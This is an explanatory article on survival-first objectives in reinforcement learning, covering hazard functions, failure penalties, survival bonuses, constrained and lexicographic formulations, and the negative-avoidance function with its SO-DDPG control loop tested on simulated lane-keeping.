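# Survival-first objectives in reinforcement learning: negative-avoidance functions, hazard functions and their effect on safety and performance

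## What it means to put survival before reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes the result and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In many tasks an attempt can also end in failure, such as when a car leaves the road, a walking robot falls over or a patient dies. The standard method accounts for failure only through its effect on the agent's reward. A survival-first objective is a training goal that prefers a lower chance of failure, even if the agent collects less reward as a result.

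Interest in self-sustaining machines is older than reinforcement learning. In *On Reward Function for Survival*, Yoshida (2016) traces it to Ashby's Homeostat, a device that stabilised its own internal state, and to Walter's simple robots, which explored a room and recharged themselves at a station. Researchers in animal behaviour also described the body as having a few vital variables, such as energy and water, that must stay inside a "viability zone". Yoshida objects that almost all the later studies used hand-written reward functions, with no guarantee that an agent maximising them would stay alive.

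In driving, crashes are so rare that a learner sees few of them, and a penalty for crashing barely changes the average reward over many uneventful trips. In 2017 Ye and colleagues therefore proposed, for simulated driving, that reaching the end of the episode should matter more than total reward. In intensive care, researchers disagreed about what to reward. Some gave the agent a score only at death or discharge, while others added intermediate rewards for signs of improvement. Nanayakkara (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, proposed directly maximising the probability of surviving the stay.

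### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of such tasks is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. For a simulated car, the state might include the speed and the position in the lane, and the action might set the steering and the throttle. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

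The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards multiplied by powers of a discount factor. This factor, written gamma (γ), is a number between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no fixed end, and it favours earlier rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a task with a single reward of 1 at the end. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, that reward is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. As a rule of thumb, an agent looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99.

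To choose well, the agent needs to know what an action is worth in the long run. The Q-function, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. The value function V(s) is the same quantity for a state, with the policy choosing the first action too. For the best possible policy, Q satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[max Q(s′,a′)]

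Here R(s,a) is the expected reward of the step, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The equation reduces a long sum to one step plus an estimate of the rest. An agent that does not know the transition probabilities can still use it through Q-learning. After each step, the agent moves its estimate of Q(s,a) a little towards the reward it received plus γ times its highest Q estimate for the next state.

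A line of five cells, also from Murphy, illustrates the equation. Entering either end cell ends the episode. Entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. With gamma at 0.9, moving down is worth 1 from the cell just above the bottom cell, 0.9 from the next cell up and 0.81 from the one above that. Moving into the top cell is worth 0. That value reflects only that reward stops there, not that entering the cell is a disaster.

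### Failure, hazard and survival

A terminal state is one that ends the episode. Formally, it leads only to itself and gives no further reward, so its future value is zero. An episode can end in failure, in success or at a time limit, and all three endings have the same future value of zero unless the designer specifies otherwise. A failure state is one that the designer wants the agent never to reach.

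When a time limit ends an episode, the record shows only that no failure had happened by then, which statisticians call right censoring. The agents in *Arrive and Survive* (2026) learn from a single bit, whether an episode ended in failure. The method counts stretches with no observed failure as survived, and the paper lists this simplification as a limitation.

The terms for measuring danger come from survival analysis, the statistical study of how long it takes for an event to occur. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) describes the hazard rate in continuous time as the rate at which the event occurs among those who have not yet experienced it. Reinforcement learning mostly uses discrete time steps, where the hazard h(s,a) is the probability of failing in the next step, given that no failure has happened yet. In the intensive-care records that Nanayakkara used,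 with one step per hour, about 0.07% of the recorded states were deaths.

The survival probability over a period is the chance that an agent doesn't fail during it. It is the product of the chances of surviving each step, so for a constant hazard h per step, the probability of surviving n steps is (1 − h)ⁿ. Even a small hazard makes failure likely over enough steps. At 2% per step, an agent has an 82% chance of surviving 10 steps and a 13% chance of surviving 100.

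A constant hazard is mathematically equivalent to discounting. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows that an agent with discount factor γ in a safe world assigns every action the same value as an agent that does not discount but has a 1 − γ chance of dying at each step. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) describes the same equivalence using a constant chance of moving to a "death" state that gives no reward. An ordinary reinforcement learner therefore values actions as if it could die at any step, with a probability that its actions do not affect.

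### Why a reward maximiser may accept failure

Suppose an agent can choose between two routes and then stays on the one it chose. The fast route pays 10 a step with a hazard of 0.02. The slow route pays 8 a step with a hazard of 0.001. Failure ends the episode and carries no penalty. On either route the agent collects r, then survives with probability 1 − h and faces the same situation again, so the Bellman equation becomes V = r + γ(1 − h)V. Solving for V gives:

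V = r / (1 − γ(1 − h))

| | Fast route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step | 10 | 8 |
| Hazard per step | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Value with γ = 0.9 | 84.7 | 79.3 |
| Value with γ = 0.99 | 335.6 | 727.9 |
| Chance of surviving 100 steps | 13% | 90% |

With gamma at 0.9, the agent takes the fast route, on which it will very probably fail within 100 steps. This is the correct choice for the objective it was given. In the denominator, a discount factor of 0.9 acts like a 10% chance of death per step, and adding the real hazard raises that to 11.8% on the fast route and 10.1% on the slow one. These figures are so close that the fast route's 25% higher reward outweighs the difference. With gamma at 0.99, the figures are 3.0% and 1.1%, and the slow route is clearly better. The preference switches at a gamma of about 0.93. Without discounting, the fast route would bring in 500 on average before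 failure and the slow one 8,000, so the short-sighted agent also does badly on total reward.

A longer horizon helps in this example, but it does not put survival first. In Pathworld, a test built by Fedus and colleagues, the agent chooses which of several paths to follow. Path i is i² steps long and gives a reward of i at its end. Each episode has a hidden hazard rate, which averages 0.05 in the main experiment, and by their formulas the chance of reaching the end of path i is 1/(1 + 0.05i²). Expected reward without discounting is highest on paths 4 and 5, at 2.22 each, but the agent dies before the end in 44% and 56% of episodes, respectively. On path 1 it dies in only 5% of episodes, but the expected reward is 0.95. Even an agent that knows the distribution of dangers exactly and does not discount future reward will accept roughly even odds of death here, because the reward is large enough.

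### Three meanings of "first priority"

Designers who say that safety comes first may have quite different rules in mind. The simplest rule subtracts a large penalty P from the agent's reward whenever it fails. In the two-route example with gamma at 0.9, any penalty above about 34 makes the slow route better. But this threshold depends on the rewards. If the fast route gave 12 per step instead of 10, the penalty would have to exceed about 140. With any fixed penalty, a large enough reward will outweigh a failure.

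A constraint removes the exchange up to a limit. The standard form is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which adds to each step a cost c alongside the reward. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write it as:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ)] ≤ d

The agent maximises expected return while keeping the expected total cost within a budget d. Milosevic and colleagues find such a budget natural for quantities that an agent uses up, such as fuel or total exposure, and less natural for signals that something is going wrong now, such as excessive force on a joint.

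Survival fits into the formula if entering a failure state has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. Since failure ends the episode, the expected undiscounted cost is then the probability of failing. The discounted cost can be much lower than that probability. With gamma at 0.9, the fast route has an expected discounted cost of only 0.17, although an agent that stays on it long enough is certain to fail. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, therefore distinguishes a limit on discounted visits to unsafe states from a limit on the probability of ever entering one. Stricter versions in the survey require the cost to stay within its limit with probability 1, over a whole episode or at every step.

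An agent can satisfy a limit on average survival by choosing at random between a route that violates the limit and a safer one. Suppose the designer requires at least a 50% chance of surviving 100 steps. The fast route alone fails this requirement, but an agent that picks it at random 52% of the time, and the safer route otherwise, has an average survival of exactly 50%. With gamma at 0.9, this mix earns the highest return the requirement allows, so the agent has no reason to be safer. If the designer requires 95%, neither route qualifies and the problem has no solution.

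Constraining risk is similar to penalising it with a weight. A common way to solve a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is to give the constraint a weight, the Lagrange multiplier λ, and raise it during training while the policy exceeds the budget. At any fixed λ, the agent maximises a single reward, r − λc, where r is the original reward and c is the quantity the budget limits. The designer chooses the acceptable level of risk, and the algorithm searches for the penalty that produces it.

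Under a strict ranking, the agent compares policies by survival alone and looks at reward only to break ties. This ordering is called lexicographic, after the way dictionaries order words. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) explain in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that no single reward number can express such an ordering, so no penalty, however large, is equivalent to it in general. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) point out in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that a ranking and a constraint lead to different policies, and that a ranking does not require the designer to know in advance how much safety the environment allows.

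A strict ranking always selects the slower of the two routes, whatever the discount factor for reward. But it would also abandon that route for a third with a reward of 0.01 per step and a hazard of 0.0009. The agent's probability of surviving 100 steps would rise from 90.5% to 91.4%, but it would collect almost no reward. Few designers who say "safety first" want that result, and most practical methods use a weight, a constraint or a ranking with some tolerance.

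### Where a survival term can enter

Whichever meaning the designer intends, the most direct way to build survival into the learning process is through the reward. *Planning or Learning* (2026) studies machine maintenance, with an agent that decides when to service a set of bearings. During training, the cost of a breakdown is multiplied by an amplifier to make the agent more cautious. Evaluation uses the original costs, so the amplifier does not distort the results. Yoshida goes further and uses the logarithm of the probability of surviving the next step as the entire reward, so the agent has no other task.

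An agent can also learn a separate score for danger alongside the Q-function. One example is the negative-avoidance function of Ye and colleagues, whose role Nanayakkara compares to that of a hazard function. Keeping the estimates of danger and reward separate prevents a high reward from hiding a high risk. The danger score has no effect, though, until another rule connects it to the agent's actions.

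The discount factor can also represent the risk of not surviving. A constant discount acts like a constant hazard, so varying the discount with the state and action lets the hazard vary too. Milosevic and colleagues multiply both the current reward and the discount factor by a continuation probability, which falls when the agent violates a limit. The agent then loses a share of its expected future reward, so the loss is larger when more reward is at stake, whereas a fixed penalty stays the same.

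Finally, a rule can restrict which actions the agent may choose. The same maintenance study tests a mask that prevents the agent from doing nothing while any working bearing has less than 25% of its estimated life left. The agent must then service a bearing, though it may still pick the wrong one. The mask still applies after training, whereas a penalty or a modified discount shapes the policy only during training and cannot block a bad action after deployment.

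## Failure penalties and survival bonuses in the reward

A fixed penalty for failure changes only the reward and leaves the rest of the learning algorithm as it was. With a penalty of P, an agent in the two-route example expects r − hP per step on a route with reward r and hazard h, so the value of the route becomes:

V = (r − hP) / (1 − γ(1 − h))

With gamma at 0.9, the fast route is worth 84.7 − 0.169P and the slow one 79.3 − 0.010P. The two are equal when P is about 34, the threshold mentioned earlier. With a penalty of 100, the fast route is worth 67.8 and the slow one 78.3, so the agent takes the slow route. The threshold depends on the discount factor as well as the rewards, and rises to about 97 at a gamma of 0.5.

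Designers rarely know the hazards in advance, so they often set the penalty by judgement. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a small car-like robot to get out of a dead end. The robot receives 500 for reaching the exit, −100 for a minor collision and −500 for a crash, plus small rewards for moving and for heading the right way. These values were chosen to make safety clearly dominate the movement rewards, and they do. But the reward for reaching the exit is as large as the penalty for a crash. Leaving aside discounting and the movement rewards, a robot that could stand still without penalty would earn more on average by trying for the exit whenever its chance of success was above 50%.

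### Rare accidents need very large penalties

The rarer an accident is, the larger the penalty has to be. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, explain this with a car learning to overtake. An episode without an accident earns between −1 and 1, depending on whether the car overtakes and how smoothly. An episode with an accident earns −P. If accidents happen with probability q, they lower the expected reward by qP. When qP is much smaller than 1, a reckless policy that overtakes more often can score higher than a careful one. To keep the probability of an accident below q, the designer must therefore make P much larger than 1/q.

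A penalty of that size makes the learning signal very noisy, because almost every episode returns a number between −1 and 1 and a very few return −P. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that the variance of the total reward is about qP². The table gives this variance for two accident probabilities, with P = 10/q.

| | q = 0.001 | q = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty P | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Average number of episodes per accident | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
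| Approximate variance of the total reward | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Episodes needed to estimate the expected reward with a standard error of 1 | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |

In both columns, accidents lower the expected reward by 10, and the agent needs about 100 accidents to measure that loss with reasonable precision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a much lower accident probability, around one in a billion. They add that the usual remedy for noise, subtracting a baseline from the reward, does not help much because the baseline is equally hard to estimate.

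They concluded that safety should not depend on the reward. In their design, the learned part of the policy chooses a speed, a position on the road and which cars to give way to. A separate planner with no learned parts turns those choices into a path that must satisfy fixed safety constraints.

The argument is strongest for methods that learn from the total reward of whole episodes. A learned value function can reflect the danger from fewer samples in states just before a crash, where the probability of crashing is far higher than q. The agent still has to reach such states and crash in some of them, and it may later forget failures that it rarely sees.

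### How large a penalty is enough

In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) looked for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy safe, whatever the other rewards are. They call a policy safe if it has the lowest achievable probability of ending in an unsafe state. That probability may still be well above zero if the environment is very random.

In their first example, the goal is two steps from the start, an unsafe state is one step away, and every step costs 1. If entering the unsafe state costs no more than an ordinary step, the best policy goes there at once and loses 1 instead of 2. Without randomness, any penalty above 2 makes the goal the better choice. If the agent can get stuck on the way to the goal, the penalty has to be larger, because failing early would save it more steps.

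For the general case, Nangue Tasse and colleagues define a "minmax penalty", which replaces the reward for entering an unsafe state:

R̄ = min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D/C}

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards in the task. D is the "diameter", the longest expected time before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. C is the "controllability". Any two policies have a state where their chances of ending safely differ most, and C is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. C approaches 0 as outcomes depend more on chance and less on the agent's choices, and the paper gives it as 1 for deterministic tasks.

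Suppose rewards lie between −0.1 and 1 and an episode lasts at most 20 steps on average. The rewards two policies collect before the end can then differ by at most 22. If the riskier policy always fails and the safer one never does, a penalty of 22 is enough to offset that difference. If the riskier policy is only 0.001 more likely to fail, the penalty must be 22,000. The reward difference is divided by C, here the difference in failure probability, for the same reason that rare accidents require large penalties.

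The 2023 paper goes too far in presenting this value as exact and claiming that any smaller penalty leads to an unsafe policy. Its own small example includes settings where a smaller penalty is enough. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024), in a poster also titled *ROSARL*, give lower and upper bounds on the minmax penalty. They also prove that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

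In the practical algorithm, the agent tracks the lowest and highest rewards it has received and the lowest and highest state values it has estimated. When it enters an unsafe state, it replaces the reward with the lowest value estimate minus the highest, or with the lowest reward if that is lower. The algorithm uses the difference between the value estimates in place of (R_min − R_max) · D and treats C as 1. In a random environment, accidents lower the value estimates, which increases the penalty.

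Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the learned penalty in a grid where the agent starts next to lava and sometimes moves in a random direction. Among fixed penalties between 0 and 5, small ones produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. When they increased the randomness, the agent learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes, but it still fell into the lava more often than it had with less randomness.

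A harder test used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among hazards, where touching a hazard ended the episode. TRPO (a standard learning algorithm) and two constrained methods with a cost limit of zero all earned high returns but kept hitting hazards. Adding the learned penalty to TRPO sharply reduced the failure rate but also lowered returns. In another version, where touching a hazard did not end the episode, the agent again had fewer violations than the others but struggled to collect reward. The theory does not cover this version because it assumes that unsafe states are terminal.

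*An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (2026), by Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, simplifies the method further by setting the penalty to the difference between the agent's highest and lowest estimated state values. The method works with any base algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

### Delay between the mistake and the penalty

If outcomes are deterministic, a fatal action leads to failure with probability 1, so the penalty does not need to be larger to make up for failure being rare. It still needs to be larger when failure is delayed, because discounting shrinks it over the steps between the action and the failure. For example, many steps may pass between the point when a car is going too fast to stop in time and the crash itself.

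Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate a sufficient penalty for this case. They assume that once failure has become unavoidable, it follows within H steps. In their formulation, the agent pays a cost at every step after failure, forever. The best policy is safe if that cost exceeds:

(r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

With gamma at 0.99, H at 10 and rewards between 0 and 1, the cost must exceed 0.106 per step, equivalent to a single penalty of about 10.6. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the single penalty must exceed about 121. The range of rewards has only doubled, but the agent can now receive negative rewards while it survives, so failure needs a much larger penalty to be worse than surviving.

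Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a more general result for deterministic systems. If the time from the point of no return to failure is at most T steps, there is always a finite penalty above which every optimal policy avoids failure whenever it can. These policies also earn the highest return that any safe policy can earn. In discrete time, a sufficient penalty is anything above:

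P* = [R_U · (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min] / γᵀ

R_U is the highest reward available once failure is unavoidable, so the first term is the most an agent can collect on the way to failing. R_out is the highest reward for a step after which failure is unavoidable, and R_in is the lowest reward for a step after which it is still avoidable. V_min is the lowest value of any state from which the agent can still stay safe, assuming it does. Dividing by γᵀ compensates for the delay. When γ is 0.9, this multiplies the bracket by 2.9 for a delay of 10 steps, by 194 for 50 steps and by more than 37,000 for 100 steps. When γ is 0.99, the factor for 100 steps is only 2.7.

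Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot on a shelf. Its reward is −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end and +1 per unit of time while it falls off the near edge, and it breaks when it lands. For one choice of shelf length and speed, their formula gives a penalty threshold of 4.4 if the fall takes one unit of time and 295 if it takes five. They therefore suggest penalising the earliest sign that failure has become unavoidable, which here is leaving the shelf rather than hitting the ground.

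The size of the failure penalty needed also depends on the other rewards. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When it earned a reward only for reaching a stable position at rest, any penalty above zero was enough. When it earned a reward of 1 for being near the right altitude at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because a satellite moving too fast to be saved could still earn reward. A different reward, which subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use, required a penalty of 136. Both figures are for a gamma of 0.6, which makes the agent give little weight to later rewards.

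These guarantees apply only when the designer tolerates no avoidable risk. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which an agent can either stay safe and earn no reward, or take a reward and fail. The designer allows a little risk, so the best permitted policy takes the reward 10% of the time. No penalty reliably produces that policy. The agent always fails if the penalty is below 10 and never fails if it is above 10. At exactly 10, it is indifferent between staying safe, taking the reward and any mixture of the two.

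The result also assumes that the agent acts optimally on exact values. Some algorithms add a bonus for acting randomly, called entropy regularisation, to keep the agent exploring. The resulting policy always gives unsafe actions some probability. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) shows that, once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the policy's most likely action matches that of the solution to the safety-constrained problem. A designer can then obtain a safe policy after training by having the agent always take its most likely action.

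### What too large a penalty does to learning

In the exact theory of Massiani and colleagues, a penalty can't be too large, because once avoiding failure is the best choice, raising the penalty further doesn't change the value of safe states. But a neural network doesn't keep the values of different states separate, so a very negative value in one state can lower the estimates for similar states, including safe ones that the agent must pass through. Massiani and colleagues write that it is an open question whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety with such approximations. They expect the best choice in practice to be the smallest penalty that is large enough.

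Thomas and colleagues trained simulated robots with several fixed penalties. Larger penalties led to substantially fewer safety violations, but the agents learned to collect reward more slowly because they explored more cautiously. The researchers' full algorithm instead recalculates the penalty from the range of rewards observed so far, and it trains partly on short sequences generated by a learned model of the environment. On four simulated robots, it matched or exceeded the returns of several safe learning methods that don't use such a model, and it committed far fewer violations.

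*CSPO* (2026) describes a related problem with penalties for violating a constraint. A penalty that grows smoothly with the size of the violation, such as a quadratic one, usually enforces the constraint exactly only as its weight goes to infinity. Designers therefore tend to choose large weights, which make policy updates noisier and can make the agent too conservative.

Researchers sometimes compare their methods with both small and large penalties. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses penalties of 1 and 1,000. In its quadrotor task, the agents with these penalties both started from a policy that could already follow a path, to avoid poor early exploration. Without that starting policy, an agent with a penalty of 1,000 may learn to avoid flying before it has learned how to do it.

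### Survival bonuses

A designer can give the agent a small constant reward for every step it survives instead of penalizing failure. Simulated walking tasks often include such a reward, known as an "alive" or "healthy" bonus. If an episode can end only in failure, a bonus of b per step has the same effect on the agent's choices as a failure penalty of γb/(1 − γ), which is the discounted value of all the bonuses the agent loses by failing. This penalty is 9b when γ = 0.9 and 99b when γ = 0.99. In the two-route example, a bonus of about 3.8 per step has the same effect as the penalty of 34.

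Because the survival bonus is part of the standard reward, an algorithm can appear to learn safe behaviour without a safety term. Thomas and colleagues removed the bonus from three of their four tasks for this reason. They also tested an agent with the bonus restored, to compare the bonus with their explicit penalty.

Tasks that look alike can give different rewards at the moment of failure. *SafeExplorer* (2026) uses three simulated robots. Ant, a four-legged robot, receives its healthy bonus of 1, minus small penalties for movement and contact, even on the step that ends the episode. Go1, a model of a commercial robot dog, receives 0 on that step, and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, receives a penalty of 1. For Ant, the reward on the last step matters much less than the future bonuses it loses, which are worth up to 99 when gamma is 0.99.

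Any reward that is never negative can act as a survival bonus if it stops at failure. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a simulated car receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, based partly on a vision-language model's judgement. The car learned to drive safely even with a collision penalty of zero, as long as it earned nothing after a crash. The paper attributes this to the reward reflecting danger before a crash happens. Losing all future reward at a crash probably helped too.

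### When ending the episode pays

If most rewards are negative, the effect is reversed. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the task needs 30 more steps, and a crash gives −10. Without discounting, finishing gives a total of −30, so the agent does better to crash at once. The designer added the step penalty to make the agent finish quickly, but crashing ends the penalties sooner. To make finishing the better choice, the crash penalty would have to exceed 30, or the reward for finishing would have to exceed 20.

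In this case, looking further ahead makes the agent less safe. With gamma at 0.99, the discounted penalties for the remaining steps total about 26, and the agent crashes. With gamma at 0.9, they total 9.6, and the agent narrowly prefers to continue. The two-route example showed the opposite, because failure there would forfeit future reward. Massiani and colleagues found both effects in the shelf example, where the required penalty first falls and then rises as the agent becomes more far-sighted.

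Something similar may have happened in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), which trains a robot arm to reach a target among pillars. At every step, the arm receives a penalty based on its distance from the target, plus a constant penalty. In early runs, touching a pillar ended the episode, and a policy without the paper's added safety term collapsed to a 100% collision rate. The researchers then let the arm pass through the pillars, with a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside one. If the early runs used the same mostly negative reward, a collision would have let the arm avoid all the remaining penalties.

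### Survival bias in imitation learning

The sign of the reward can also distort methods that learn the reward from data. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's. It outputs D(s,a), the estimated probability that an action came from the expert, and the agent earns reward for actions that resemble the expert's. (This D is unrelated to the diameter above.) *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that common versions of this reward favour long or short episodes regardless of what the expert did.

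One version of the reward in adversarial imitation learning is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output. This reward is never negative, and the agent implicitly gets zero once an episode ends, so it collects more reward by staying alive. To measure this effect, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that always output 0.5, which gave the agent the same reward for every action. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the agent still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score. It had seen no expert data, yet it did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the method has learned the expert's goals.

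The same bonus does harm when the expert finishes quickly. In a three-state example, the expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. An agent that steps back from the second state to the first can collect the reward for the first move again. With a discount factor of 0.99, this detour lowers the agent's return only if the reward for the first move is less than about 2% of the reward for the final move. With a fully trained discriminator, it would be about 63%. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible, an agent with this reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

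Another version, log(D), is never positive and has the opposite bias. It suits tasks the agent should finish quickly, but when the expert's aim is to stay upright, the agent learns to end the episode early. A third version can take either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's clumsy actions from the expert's and gives them mostly negative rewards, so the agent may again learn to end episodes early.

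Kostrikov and colleagues corrected the bias by also learning a reward for the end of the episode. They marked each state to show whether the episode was over, and trained the discriminator on the final states too. The agent can then earn reward for ending at a goal if the expert's episodes end there, but it earns less for ending early when the expert keeps going, because that looks unlike the expert. They also tried adding the whole future value of the final state in a single calculation, but training was much less stable.

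Similar problems have since appeared with hand-written rewards. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) uses a method that scales down the reward when a robot violates a constraint. If the reward includes penalties for wasting power or moving abruptly, the scaling reduces those too. A violation that halves the reward also halves the penalties, and a severe enough violation removes them entirely, so the robot has an incentive to violate constraints to escape penalties. The paper removes this incentive by making every term non-negative, so that the robot earns a reward for smooth, efficient movement instead of a penalty for the opposite. In a task that ends at a goal, however, this change can bring back the incentive to delay that Kostrikov and colleagues found, unless reaching the goal earns more reward than continuing.

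## The negative-avoidance function

In *Survival-oriented reinforcement learning model*, Ye, Ma and colleagues (2017) gave the agent a second learned function that scores danger and can override the agent's planned action. They left the reward unchanged, whereas methods that use penalties and bonuses build survival into it. They tested their method on a simulated car that had to stay in its lane.

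They wanted to solve two training problems. Small changes to the reward or to the random noise used for exploration could greatly change how long a driving agent took to learn. Agents also got stuck in local optima, which are policies that small changes can't improve, even though a very different policy would do better. They were also concerned about safety, and cited Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' argument that rare accidents need extremely large penalties.

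Ye and colleagues start from a "survival proposition", which holds that reaching the maximum number of steps in an episode matters more than maximising total reward. By this standard, a policy that fails halfway is worse than one that lasts to the limit, even if it collects more reward. When the current policy can't reach the limit, the algorithm should try another. Read literally, the proposition ranks survival strictly above reward, but the method they built from it gives survival a weaker priority.

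### Labelling danger from early endings

A simulator does not report how dangerous a situation is, but it does show when an episode ends early. Ye and colleagues take an early ending as a sign that some of the steps before it were dangerous. Their negative-avoidance function D(s,a) gives each pair of state and action a score between 0 and 1. The score should be 0 at the start of an episode, rise on average as the end approaches, and reach 1 at the last step. In the main tests, the label for step i of an episode that ended at step n was:

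Dᵢ = exp(−(n − i)² / (2 · min(20, n/5)²))

This is the rising half of a bell curve that peaks at the final step. Ye and colleagues chose the shape for convenience. For an episode of 100 steps, the width n/5 is 20 steps, so the denominator is 2 × 20² = 800. The label is 1 at step 100, exp(−400/800) = 0.61 at step 80, and exp(−1600/800) = 0.14 at step 60. Longer episodes have the same labels at the same distances from the end, because the width never exceeds 20 steps. In an episode of 50 steps, the width is 10 and the label is 0.14 twenty steps before the end. At step 0 the label is never more than about 0.000004, which is close enough to the required zero.

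A neural network then learns to predict these labels from the state and the action. This is supervised learning, so each label is taken as the correct answer. However, the labels are based only on how many steps were left, not on any measurement of danger.

The label covers a very short time. The tests used TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. The software updates the car every 20 milliseconds of simulated time, according to the manual, *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013). If the agent chooses an action at every update, 20 steps last 0.4 seconds, and the label is below 0.05 for any step more than a second before the end. A car travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 1 g needs 2.8 seconds to stop. If it enters a bend too fast, the decisive mistake may come well before the labels start to rise.

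The label can also mark the right action as dangerous. Suppose the car accelerates towards a bend, brakes hard in the last half-second and still hits the barrier. The braking gets labels near 1 and the acceleration labels near 0. Episodes in which braking prevented a crash could correct this, but only if they enter the training data with low labels. The formula contains no step limit, so it makes sense only for episodes that ended early. It would mark the last steps of a successfully completed drive as dangerous. If the network learns only from failed episodes, all its examples of safe driving come from the early parts of drives that later failed.

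The score is also not a probability, because it depends on how soon a crash comes as well as how likely it is. If the car always crashes exactly 20 steps after a given state, that state has a label of 0.61, although the crash is certain. The average label is the same for a state from which the car crashes at once in 61% of cases and otherwise drives on for a long time.

### The control loop

To let the danger score change what the car does, Ye and colleagues added an override rule that works on top of any algorithm that maximises reward. For the tests they used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, developed for continuous actions such as a steering angle. Ordinary Q-learning has to find the action with the highest Q-value at every step, which is slow when there are infinitely many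 actions. DDPG avoids the search by training two networks. The critic estimates Q(s,a), and the actor outputs an action directly. After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, the critic moves its estimate towards:

r + γQ′(s′, μ′(s′))

Here Q′ and μ′ are copies of the critic and the actor that change slowly to keep the target stable. The actor adjusts its output in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. DDPG adds random noise to each action to explore. It stores every step in a memory called a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, so it can also learn from actions that its actor did not choose.

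Ye and colleagues call the combined algorithm Survival-Oriented DDPG, or SO-DDPG. It repeats the following steps:

1. The agent observes the current state.
2. The actor proposes an action, and the algorithm adds noise to it.
3. The danger network scores the previous state and action.
4. The agent compares this score with the reward it received for the previous step. If the danger score is higher, it replaces the proposed action a with another action f(a). Otherwise it keeps a.
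5. The simulator carries out the action and returns a reward and the next state. If the episode ends, the algorithm labels its steps.
6. DDPG trains on the rewards, and the danger network trains on the labels.

In the lane-keeping tests, f(a) was −a, the negative of the proposed action with its noise. Ye and colleagues reasoned that a policy stuck in a local optimum takes actions that lead towards that optimum, so the opposite actions should lead away from it.

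They describe the problem as a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises its return while keeping the reward at each step larger than the danger. Unlike the usual form, theirs has no cost budget or Lagrange multiplier. The actor and the critic learn only from the original reward. The danger network affects them indirectly, by changing which actions the car tries and so which experiences enter the replay buffer. In training, the override therefore works mainly as a rule for exploration. If the car later drove without the override, its policy would favour survival only to the extent that the reward did.

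### The lane-keeping tests

The car drove on a single track, CG Speedway number 1, and an episode ended if it collided or got stuck. Ye and colleagues used two reward functions:

r = v cos θ

r = 70 tanh(v cos θ / 70)

In both, v is the car's speed in the direction it is facing and θ is the angle between that direction and the track. The first reward is the speed along the track. The second is almost identical at low speed but cannot exceed 70. It gives 53 at a speed of 70 and 67 at a speed of 140, so the car gains little by going very fast.

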